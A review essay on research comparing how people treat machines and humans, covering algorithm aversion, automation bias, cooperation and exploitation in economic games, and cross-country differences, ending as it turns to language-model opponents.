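# Why people treat errors and rivalry with machines differently than with humans

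## What is being compared, and how it is measured

People often respond differently to the same act depending on whether it comes from a machine or a person. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on these differences, mostly since the 1990s. "Machine" here can mean a statistical formula, a computer player, a robot or an AI system.

The ultimatum game is a simple case. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they played the responder. Each person received ten proposals for splitting $10 from human partners and the same ten from a computer. They accepted every even split. When a proposal left them only $1 or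 $2, they rejected it significantly more often if they believed a person had made it, although rejecting it cost them the same amount in both cases.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives an everyday example of how people react to mistakes. A driver leaves the usual route on a hunch and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug that off, but if a GPS device had suggested the same detour, many of them would hesitate to trust it again. The paper's experiments support this illustration.

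People were harsher on a person than on a machine for making a mean offer, but they seem to be harsher on a machine for making a bad forecast, so a general dislike of machines can't explain both reactions.

Most of the research addresses one of a few questions. How much trust does a machine lose after a mistake, compared with a person who makes the same one? Do people follow a machine's advice or a person's? Whom do they blame when a machine harms someone? Do they treat a machine as fairly and honestly as they would a person? Do they try as hard when they compete against a machine or work with one? The answers matter in practice because people now check a great deal of AI work and are accountable for decisions that AI systems helped to make.

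### Terms

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion, which means relying on an algorithm less than on a person who performs equally well or worse, often after seeing the algorithm err. The performance condition is essential because it is sensible to ignore a bad algorithm. Usage has drifted since then. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, when it was about what happens after people see an algorithm fail. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a paper on dishonesty, defines aversion as a conscious or unconscious resistance to relying on algorithms even when they outperform people, with no mention of errors.

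Logg and colleagues coined the term "algorithm appreciation" for people giving the same advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion describe results from different situations, so one person could easily show both, trusting the algorithm more at first and less after its first visible mistake. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 onwards, finds that the evidence does not fit a simple account of either appreciation or aversion.

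Perceived mind is the extent to which people think something can plan and act (agency) and feel (experience). Perceived stakes are how much people think an outcome matters, including whether it can hurt anyone on the other side. One can be high while the other is low. For example, a company's bidding program has no feelings to hurt, but the company loses money when the program loses.

The counterpart is the person or machine that someone plays, works or competes with. A label effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by what they hear about the counterpart, while the counterpart's own behaviour stays the same. An opponent effect is a change caused by how the counterpart plays, while the description stays the same. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) separate the two in an auction experiment and call the label effect the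 "information effect". Sanfey and colleagues measured a label effect, because the human and computer offers were identical.

### Two numbers

Studies of advice usually follow a fixed procedure. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

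Suppose the first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. A final estimate of 66 would score 1.3, but Logg and colleagues changed scores above 1 to 1 and negative scores to 0. The measure becomes less reliable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because a tiny shift then produces a large weight, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

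Effect size d is the difference between two group means divided by the groups' standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the mean. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who read that the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants gave it 0.30. The standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.35, so d is about 0.15 / 0.36, or 0.42. That is a respectable effect for a one-line change of wording, but the two groups still overlapped heavily in how far they moved toward the advice.

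### Why a study needs a human comparison

Without its human group, that experiment would show only that people moved less than halfway towards nearly perfect advice from an algorithm. A researcher could easily have reported this as distrust of algorithms. The result looks worse against the usual benchmark, which is that people should generally average advice from one randomly chosen person with their own view, giving it a weight of 0.5. This advice pooled hundreds of estimates, so it deserved more weight than that.

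But people discount nearly all advice. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants typically moved only 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, so 0.45 is high by comparison. The algorithm-only result accurately describes how people treat algorithms, but it doesn't show whether they treat humans any better. Likewise, if inspectors miss a third of a machine's errors, we can't call that special leniency towards machines without knowing how many of a colleague's errors they would miss.

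The choice of human comparison also matters. When participants choose between an algorithm's forecast and their own, a preference for their own may show overconfidence and have little to do with algorithms. When the alternative is a doctor or another expert, they may reasonably believe that the expert is better. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, where a negative sign means a less favourable response to AI. Their online data page, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives an average of −0.27 for comparisons with human experts and 0.01 for comparisons with non-experts. Four fifths of the effect sizes came from comparisons with experts, so the overall average mostly reflects how people rank AI against experts. For 275 of the 440 effects, the page doesn't list how well the AI performed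 relative to the human, and in those cases a preference for the human may partly be a guess about which is better at the task.

### What the designs can show

Many studies use stories. For example, one group reads that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, another reads the same account with a human driver, and both say how much blame the driver deserves. This is the only practical way to study deaths and serious injuries, but readers have nothing at stake when they answer, and people may not act as they say they would. In other studies, participants bet real money on a forecast or divide a sum of it.

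Only 52 of the 440 effects that Zehnle and colleagues collected came from studies with monetary incentives. Those averaged −0.16, against −0.22 for the rest. Studies that recorded behaviour averaged −0.14, against −0.23 for other measures. Both differences suggest weaker aversion when choices are real, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Zehnle and colleagues describe resistance to AI as "often an artifact of how researchers study it", which seems too strong if these two contrasts are the evidence. There are too few studies with monetary incentives to tell whether money removes most of the effect or none of it.

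A second choice is whether each participant meets one agent or both. Sanfey and colleagues could work with 19 people because each one answered both the human and the computer offers, so differences in temperament cancelled out. But participants who meet both can see what the experiment is about, and may exaggerate a difference they would otherwise hardly notice. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was twice as large when participants saw both (−0.38) as when they saw one (−0.19), though these figures come from different studies on different topics, so the design may not explain the whole gap. People who compare the two directly also do not always favour the human. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people pick their adviser for the photograph task, 39 picked the algorithm over another participant.

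Sanfey and colleagues deceived their participants by introducing each one to ten supposed partners and then showing offers from a fixed list. This gave them exact control, since only the supposed source of the offers varied. But the method depends on participants believing the story. Anyone who saw through it would have treated the "human" offers as computer offers, which would shrink the measured difference. Many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants, partly because people who expect lies stop taking instructions at face value.

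Truthful labels take more ingenuity. Logg and colleagues exploited the fact that averaging is itself a simple algorithm, so they could honestly attribute one number either to a group of people or to an algorithm. In a live contest there is no such trick. An honest experimenter can't tell someone "you are facing a human" and then supply an AI, so some combinations of description and opponent have to stay empty. Ferraz and Houf got around this by telling some participants that they faced one of two types of opponent with equal probability. That sentence is true for people who then meet a human and for people who then meet an AI, and comparing them gives the opponent effect. People who meet the same AI after different true descriptions give the label effect. In simplified form the model is

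outcome = α + β × (actual opponent) + γ × (what the participant read) + error

where α is the typical outcome for people who read only that they had "an opponent" and who faced a human. The opponent effect is β and the label effect is γ. An experiment that changes the description and the opponent together can only estimate some mixture of the two.

### The two dimensions of perceived mind

Several explanations of these differences depend on what mental capacities, if any, people think machines have. The standard measure comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which 2,040 people completed 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, participants compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one question, such as which character is better able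 to feel pain. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities.

Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping ratings that rise and fall together. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, formed a factor they named Experience. Seven others, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, formed Agency. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and Agency for 8%. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a 2026 study of how people feel about eating moving gelatin objects, summarises the result for robots as scoring below adult humans on both factors, and much further below on Experience.

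Despite the 88 to 8 split, respondents' moral judgements give a reason to keep Agency, the smaller dimension. Their judgements of which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated far more strongly with Agency (0.82) than with Experience (0.22). Their judgements of which character it would be more painful to harm correlated strongly with Experience (0.85) and only weakly with Agency (0.26). So people might hold a robot responsible to some degree while feeling little reluctance to hurt it. These correlations are based on only 13 characters, though, so the exact values deserve little trust.

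Later studies have partly replicated this structure. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) reports a similar pair of factors, split more evenly at 43% and 19%, in ratings participants gave after playing a game, but morality fell under Experience. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, found three components in each of four studies. They called these body, heart and mind, and each component mixed elements of experience and agency. The two dimensions are probably best treated as a useful simplification.

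### Candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed many reasons why people treat machines differently. Most come down to five, and each suggests its own test.

- People may expect different levels of accuracy. If a machine ought to be nearly perfect, a single error reveals more about it than the same error reveals about a person. Dietvorst and colleagues list older suggestions along these lines, such as a wish for perfect forecasts and a belief that people learn from experience while algorithms don't. Telling participants the true error rates in advance should then narrow the gap.
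- A machine may seem to have no mind, so that it can neither mean an insult nor suffer from one. The gap should then shrink as the machine appears more able to plan or feel.
- There may be no social pressure. Altruism, envy and the sense that someone is watching all affect how hard people try and how well they behave, and a machine may trigger none of them.
- There may be nobody on the other side who gains or loses. An experimenter can test this by paying the machine's winnings to a real person.
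- People may expect a machine to act differently, for instance to play without mercy or never to return a favour. This can only matter where the counterpart still has a move to make.

No single explanation is likely to cover everything. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a human that performed equally well. People were less generous and less morally engaged with machines, and ascribed less agency and responsibility to them. Their trust, strategic choices in economic games and task performance did not differ significantly on average. This pattern favours explanations based on whether people think machines have minds or can be harmed over a general reluctance to deal with machines. However, results for self-reported trust varied widely between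 studies, so an average difference near zero may hide aversion to machines in some settings and appreciation of them in others.

The ultimatum game rules out some explanations for the difference. Accuracy is irrelevant because nobody is forecasting anything. Expectations about the counterpart's next move are also irrelevant, because the responder moves last, plays each human partner once, and knows that the other partners will never learn of the decision. Three explanations remain: only a person intends an unfair offer, only a person loses money when it is rejected, and facing a person brings social pressure. Sanfey and colleagues' design cannot separate them. Having a computer play on behalf of a real person would help, because a rejection would then take money from someone who hadn't chosen the offer.

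## Formulas, autopilots and the expectation of perfection, 1954–2010

The earliest comparisons of people and machines were almost entirely about accuracy, which plays no part in the ultimatum game. Their results were puzzling because clinicians kept to their own judgement although simple formulas predicted better, while pilots and students in simulators followed automatic systems even when the dials in front of them showed something different.

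### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about how professionals predict such things as which patients will recover and which prisoners will reoffend. He distinguished clinical prediction, in which an expert reads the facts of a case and forms a judgement, from statistical prediction, in which a formula or table converts the facts into a forecast that nobody adjusts. For many of these formulas, a clerk could add up the scores by hand. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the expert or better.

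The result hardly changed as more studies were done. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons in the journal *Science* in 1989. By 1996 there were 136, on a wide range of subjects, and Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formulas were almost invariably equal or superior to the experts. In a full meta-analysis published in 2000, Grove and other colleagues found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly beat the experts in 33–47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6–16%. The 6% figure represents 8 of the 136 studies.

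The remaining studies were roughly ties, so "experts seldom beat formulas" is a safer summary than "formulas beat experts". Formulas also cost much less to run. That conclusion has held up. A later analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners found that statistical methods improved accuracy by 13% in its most stringent comparisons.

One of the professionals' arguments for carrying on as before was that a formula describes groups, whereas a doctor treats one patient. But a patient choosing between an operation that 90% of people survive and one that 50% survive would be unwise to ignore the figures because they come from other people. A better argument was that experts notice things no formula includes. Meehl himself supplied the standard example, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a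 leg should overrule it. Such exceptions do occur, but experts seem to find too many of them. In the 2000 meta-analysis, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included interviews, where one would expect them to notice such details.

Grove and Meehl also suggested less flattering causes of the resistance, including fear of losing work, attachment to particular theories and a feeling that formulas dehumanise patients. They favoured formulas themselves, so this is one side's account of the other's motives. The studies they counted measured how accurate each method was, not how often or why professionals refused a formula. The professionals were also choosing between a formula and their own judgement, so some of the resistance may have been overconfidence.

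Hillel Einhorn, a psychologist who studied decision-making, offered another explanation in 1986. Clinicians look for the causes in each case, so they see a wrong prediction as a failure to understand something, whereas statisticians assume that some error is unavoidable. Einhorn argued that people who accept this make fewer errors.

A guessing game shows how this can be true. Suppose a light comes on red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, in random order. People who hunt for a pattern tend to guess red on about 70% of the turns. If their guesses have no real connection to the sequence, they are right this often:

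0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

Someone who predicts a red light every time is right 70% of the time, but never predicts a green one and knows in advance that 30% of the guesses will be wrong. Doctors who adopt a formula accept the same trade-off with their patients, and might understandably find it distasteful. Looking for causes risks superstition and an illusion of control, but Einhorn did not think settling for the odds was always better, because people who do so may overlook a real cause and lose the chance to do something about it.

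### Operators and automatic systems

Researchers who studied factories and cockpits had the opposite worry. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the human operator's job harder. Designers tend to see operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator still has to do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, watch the system, and take over when it fails.

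Automation erodes the abilities operators need when they have to take over. Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people learn by trying things and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment, and this takes time to work out. At manually run plants, some operators arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system has to act without that understanding, usually when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than normal.

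Monitoring the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert wouldn't help either, because they would stop trusting it.

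Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because companies install computers to weigh more factors than an operator can, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough for that. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task".

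Bainbridge's paper was an essay and reported no experiment. Little in its argument depends on how people feel about machines, since a colleague who almost never made a mistake would be just as tedious to supervise. One of her anecdotes does suggest resistance to automation, as she knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The same workforce could evidently dislike a machine and be badly placed to supervise it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

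Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested part of the argument in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. At a simulated cockpit, 24 adults tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and the participants had to catch any that the computer missed. The computer caught 14 faults in every block for some participants, 9 in every block for others, and alternated between 14 and 9 for the rest. All participants were told beforehand that the computer was not completely reliable.

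People whose computer alternated between performance levels were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Detection stayed low among people whose computer performed at a constant level. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant groups then improved but still caught a smaller share of faults than the others.

People whose computer caught 9 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period did not monitor it significantly better than people whose computer caught 14, although the less reliable computer needed closer watching. With 24 people spread over four schedules, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The procedure may also explain the result. When the computer failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and a fault that nobody noticed cleared itself after ten seconds. Participants who had stopped checking therefore saw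 few of the errors that would have given them a reason to resume.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. Those with constant automation again detected far fewer failures, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the computer's schedule. Blind faith in the computer is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Busy people seem to have shifted their attention away from the task that was apparently being done for them. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automatic, so "complacency" may be too harsh a word for behaviour that partly consisted of following instructions.

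### Missed events and wrong instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment on automation bias in 1999. It added a comparison group without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

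Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The scoring was lenient for both groups, since any button press counted as noticing the event. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although checking the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake.

These numbers have made the experiment famous as a demonstration of blind trust, but students with the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong. Their total was almost exactly what they would have scored by obeying the aid every time. If all mistakes were equally serious, relying on the aid was a reasonable way to get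 through a busy task, but in a real cockpit one missed warning can matter more than ten routine button presses.

The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who said the aid allowed them to offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with following wrong instructions was 0.66. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka and colleagues thought that people take mental shortcuts, make less effort when a computer shares the work, as they do in human teams, and defer to the computer as an authority. The correlation best fits the explanation that people make less effort when work is shared, but it comes from only 39 people and can't show the direction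 of cause and effect.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction made a difference to either kind of error. Students who learned about the two kinds of error in advance followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events for which no instruction appeared.

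Professional pilots did no better when a warning system falsely announced an engine fire during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them that there were five other signs of a fire to check. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone would not have been enough to justify a shutdown. In a separate study, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one.

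Later research has broadly upheld these results. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for attention, as the 1993 experiments had suggested. Later laboratory work also found that people follow wrong advice for different reasons. Some don't check the other information, some check it and discount it, and some look at it without taking it in.

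Experiments in this tradition usually compared a machine with no machine, or one machine with another. Skitka's students never worked with a human assistant who missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Perhaps they would have relied on a person just as heavily.

### The expectation of perfection

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues compared automated and human assistants in 2002. Nearly 275 students took part in one of three experiments on a visual detection task, in which either an automated or a human aid could help them decide whether a target was present. The students favoured the automated aid in questionnaires, but they were more likely to neglect advice from a good automated aid than from a good human one. They also tended to rely on themselves, whichever aid they had.

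To explain why people's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour, the researchers proposed that people hold a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines will perform almost without error. Trust in a machine therefore starts high and drops sharply after a visible mistake, whereas people expect a human helper to make occasional mistakes. Madhavan and Wiegmann developed the idea in their 2007 review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*.

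The expectation that machines will be perfect could explain both why pilots trust automation too much and why clinicians resist statistical formulas. Automatic systems in a cockpit seldom fail visibly, so crews keep their high expectations and stop checking. A statistical formula has a known error rate, so it disappoints people before they have used it. Einhorn's clinicians, who were unwilling to accept error as inevitable, would then have shared this expectation with pilots who trust a warning light.

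High expectations alone would not make trust collapse, though. Imagine someone who is 95% sure that a machine is sound, in which case it errs once in 1,000 uses, and who allows a 5% chance that it is faulty and errs in 30% of uses. The expected error rate is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%. Now the machine makes one mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is faulty becomes

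(0.05 × 0.30) / 0.016 ≈ 0.94

and the expected error rate jumps to about 28%. This is a perfectly rational response. The jump comes from the belief that a machine either works or is broken. A person who was confident that the machine always errs in about 1.6% of uses would barely react to a single mistake, despite having equally high expectations at the start.

A 2015 study by Stephanie Merritt and colleagues provides some evidence that the distinction between high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking about it matters. They measured the two separately with a questionnaire, then had participants work with imperfect aids. Participants who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but those with higher expectations did not. This supports the 2002 proposal's claim about all-or-none thinking and counts against its claim about high expectations, which gave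 the schema its name.

In the 2002 experiments, the researchers measured the students' opinions of the aids and how much they used them. They inferred the schema and the sudden fall in trust to explain why the two didn't match. The mismatch could have other explanations. For example, people may say machines are accurate because it sounds sensible, but still feel more comfortable taking advice from a person.

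Some of the earlier results also fit the account poorly. Skitka's students had come to underrate the aid, as the account predicts for people who have seen a machine err, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. People can evidently use a machine they rate poorly or reject one they rate highly. The account also leaves out workload, which made a large difference in the 1993 experiments, and professional pride, which clinicians had much more reason to feel than students in a detection task.

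A direct test would show some people the mistakes of a machine or a person, hide those mistakes from others, and then have everyone choose whose judgement to bet on. The forecasting experiments that began in 2015 did much of this.

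## Fairness, guilt and honesty towards a machine, from 1994

In experiments published in 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University studied whether people were polite to computers. They took findings from social psychology about how two people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the findings still held. They often did. People rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when another computer did, much as they might praise a colleague's talk more warmly to the colleague's face. Researchers use the phrase "computers are social actors" for the idea that people apply social rules to computers.

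Hot Air's *No mercy for robots?* (2013) describes a later experiment in which Nass tested whether people return a computer's favours. Participants first worked with a computer that was either helpful or unhelpful, then had the chance to help a computer with a boring colour-matching task. Those whose computer had been helpful did far more matching for it than for another computer in the room, while those with an unhelpful computer did more for the other one.

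Both experiments show that people carry some social habits over to machines. Because they compared one computer with another, they don't show whether those habits are as strong as they are between people. Being polite also requires no sacrifice, and matching colours takes only a little time.

In Sanfey and colleagues' ultimatum game study, responders more often gave up $1 or $2 to reject an unfair offer when they thought it came from a person rather than a computer. People may well apply the same rules to computers, only less strictly, so this result doesn't contradict Nass.

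### Envy without guilt

People can react to unfairness by objecting when they get less than others or by feeling guilty when they get more. De Melo and Gratch (2015) reported in *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* that people have only the first reaction with machines. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch published a second paper, *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (2016), a few months later.

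If this is right, people should object when a machine treats them unfairly but feel free to treat it unfairly themselves. The evidence supports the claim about guilt fairly well, at least in Western countries, but the claim about envy is less certain. For example, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, attribute part of the poorer performance of people who work with robots to a lack of envy towards the robots.

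### Bots that lose cooperation when people recognise them

Most later experiments used games in which two players can help or exploit each other. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the same two players meet repeatedly, they can reward cooperation and punish defection, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

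In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people in the US and Canada play at least 50 rounds of this game. Of these, 350 played another person and 348 played S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. About half of each group read a false description of their partner. Lying to participants has the drawbacks described earlier, but it let the researchers test all four combinations of partner and description, and so separate the opponent effect from the label effect.

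People cooperated in 46% of rounds with a bot and 41% with a human, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the 50 rounds while the bots kept it steady. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. A bot that passed as human therefore drew more cooperation than a real human did, while a declared bot drew less for most of the game. The declared bot caught up only towards the end, after cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

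Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe this as a prior bias against bots that experience did not correct. But a prior bias should show in the first round, and the description made no significant difference then. A difference appeared in round two and persisted in round three, whatever the partner had done before. Perhaps people are willing to try either kind of partner at first but give up on a machine sooner. The first-round estimate was imprecise, so the experiment may also have missed a small initial bias.

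The bots' behaviour may also explain part of the ten-point gap. S++ has a target payoff that starts at 3 points a round, the reward for mutual cooperation. When people defect, the target falls and the algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further for bots that people recognised as bots. So in a repeated game a label can change how the opponent plays, and some of the apparent prejudice may be people reacting to a partner that their own defections had made less cooperative.

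Another 190 people learned that they faced a bot and read that people seem to do better if they treat the bot like a human. They behaved much like those who had not read this advice. The advice was probably sound, because people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), although this alone doesn't show that cooperating raised their earnings.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

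People might refuse to cooperate with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of it. A repeated game mixes these motives with reputation and revenge, so Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used games that each participant played only once. They asked participants what they would do and what they expected the other player to do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role, and participants read that its developers meant it to reason similarly to humans.

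In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player nothing. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In the stag hunt, the best reply to a cooperative partner is to cooperate, but cooperating alone earns nothing. The researchers designed the reciprocity game themselves. The first player can trust the second, the second can return the trust at some risk and for no extra gain, and the first then decides whether to share the proceeds or take everything.

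The table gives the results in dollars (a point was worth two cents). The payoff columns show what the participant earns if the other player cooperates.

| Decision | Earns by cooperating | Earns by defecting | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | $1.40 | $2.00 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | $1.40 | $2.00 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | $1.40 | $2.00 | 69% | 56% |
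| Reciprocity, last move | $1.00 | $2.00 | 43% | 22% |
| Trust, first player | $1.40 | $0.60 | 74% | 78% |
| Stag hunt | $2.00 | $1.00 | 86% | 80% |

People betrayed the AI more than they betrayed humans in the first four rows, where a player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. There was no significant difference in the last two rows, where betrayal brings no gain. The stag hunt is also evidence against the idea that people simply want to beat machines. Few people defected in it, even though defecting against a cooperative partner would have put them ahead of the AI, because it would also have earned them less money than cooperating.

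Expectations can't explain why people cooperated less with AI than with humans. Among second players in the trust game, 79% expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% expected an AI to. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 59% and 52%, and the difference was not significant. Among players who expected cooperation in that game, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

The evidence is stronger for some games than for others. The trust game had 403 participants, and the gap of 41 points between second players is far too large to be chance. The prisoner's dilemma and chicken had about 200 each. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests for those two games because their hypothesis predicted the direction, and two-sided tests would have put both results just outside the usual 5% threshold. The data on the last move of the reciprocity game come from only 100 people, but that move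 is the clearest test of exploitation because by then the participant knows that the partner took a risk to be kind. People who took everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI, as de Melo and colleagues would have predicted.

This pattern also helps explain why the review by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues found less generosity towards machines but no average difference in strategic choices. When people need a machine's cooperation, they seem to cooperate about as readily as they would with a person. They are less generous to the machine than to a person once it has cooperated and they have nothing more to gain from it.

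### A comparison with Japan

All those participants came from the US. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues translated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma into Japanese and ran them with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In the trust game, 66% of second players in Japan cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, compared with 75% and 34% in the US. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated about equally often with both, at 41% and 42%.

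Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI reported average guilt of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a human. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt about as guilty after exploiting a human. The American figures suggest that people don't feel guilty about exploiting machines, but the contrast with humans is modest, since most Americans didn't feel very guilty about exploiting a person either.

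The data don't establish that exploitation of machines is "absent in Japan", as the paper's abstract says. In the decisions that tested exploitation, pooled across the two games, 69% of Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The claim that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the US has better support, but that support comes from the trust game, and the difference between the countries was not significant in the prisoner's dilemma.

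Timing is another possible problem, because the Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, after the Americans. When the researchers repeated the game of chicken with an AI during the pandemic, people cooperated more than they had before, so something other than nationality could have affected the results. But when the researchers repeated the trust game, participants still exploited the AI.

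It is unclear why Japanese participants felt worse. Karpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations, none of which their experiment tested. They cite a study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, which would fit the explanation based on perceived mind. They also suggest that Japanese participants may care more about their reputation, or may more readily imagine a person who benefits when the AI does well.

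### Language models as opponents

Until about 2023, the machine in these experiments was usually a simple program that participants had never encountered. Language models are different because many people have already used them and formed a view of what they can do.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) used a guessing game to study these expectations. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so a sensible choice is about 33. But if the others have worked this out too, 22 is better, and so on down to zero, the only choice nobody would regret if everyone reasoned perfectly. A player who chooses a low number therefore probably expects the others to reason well.

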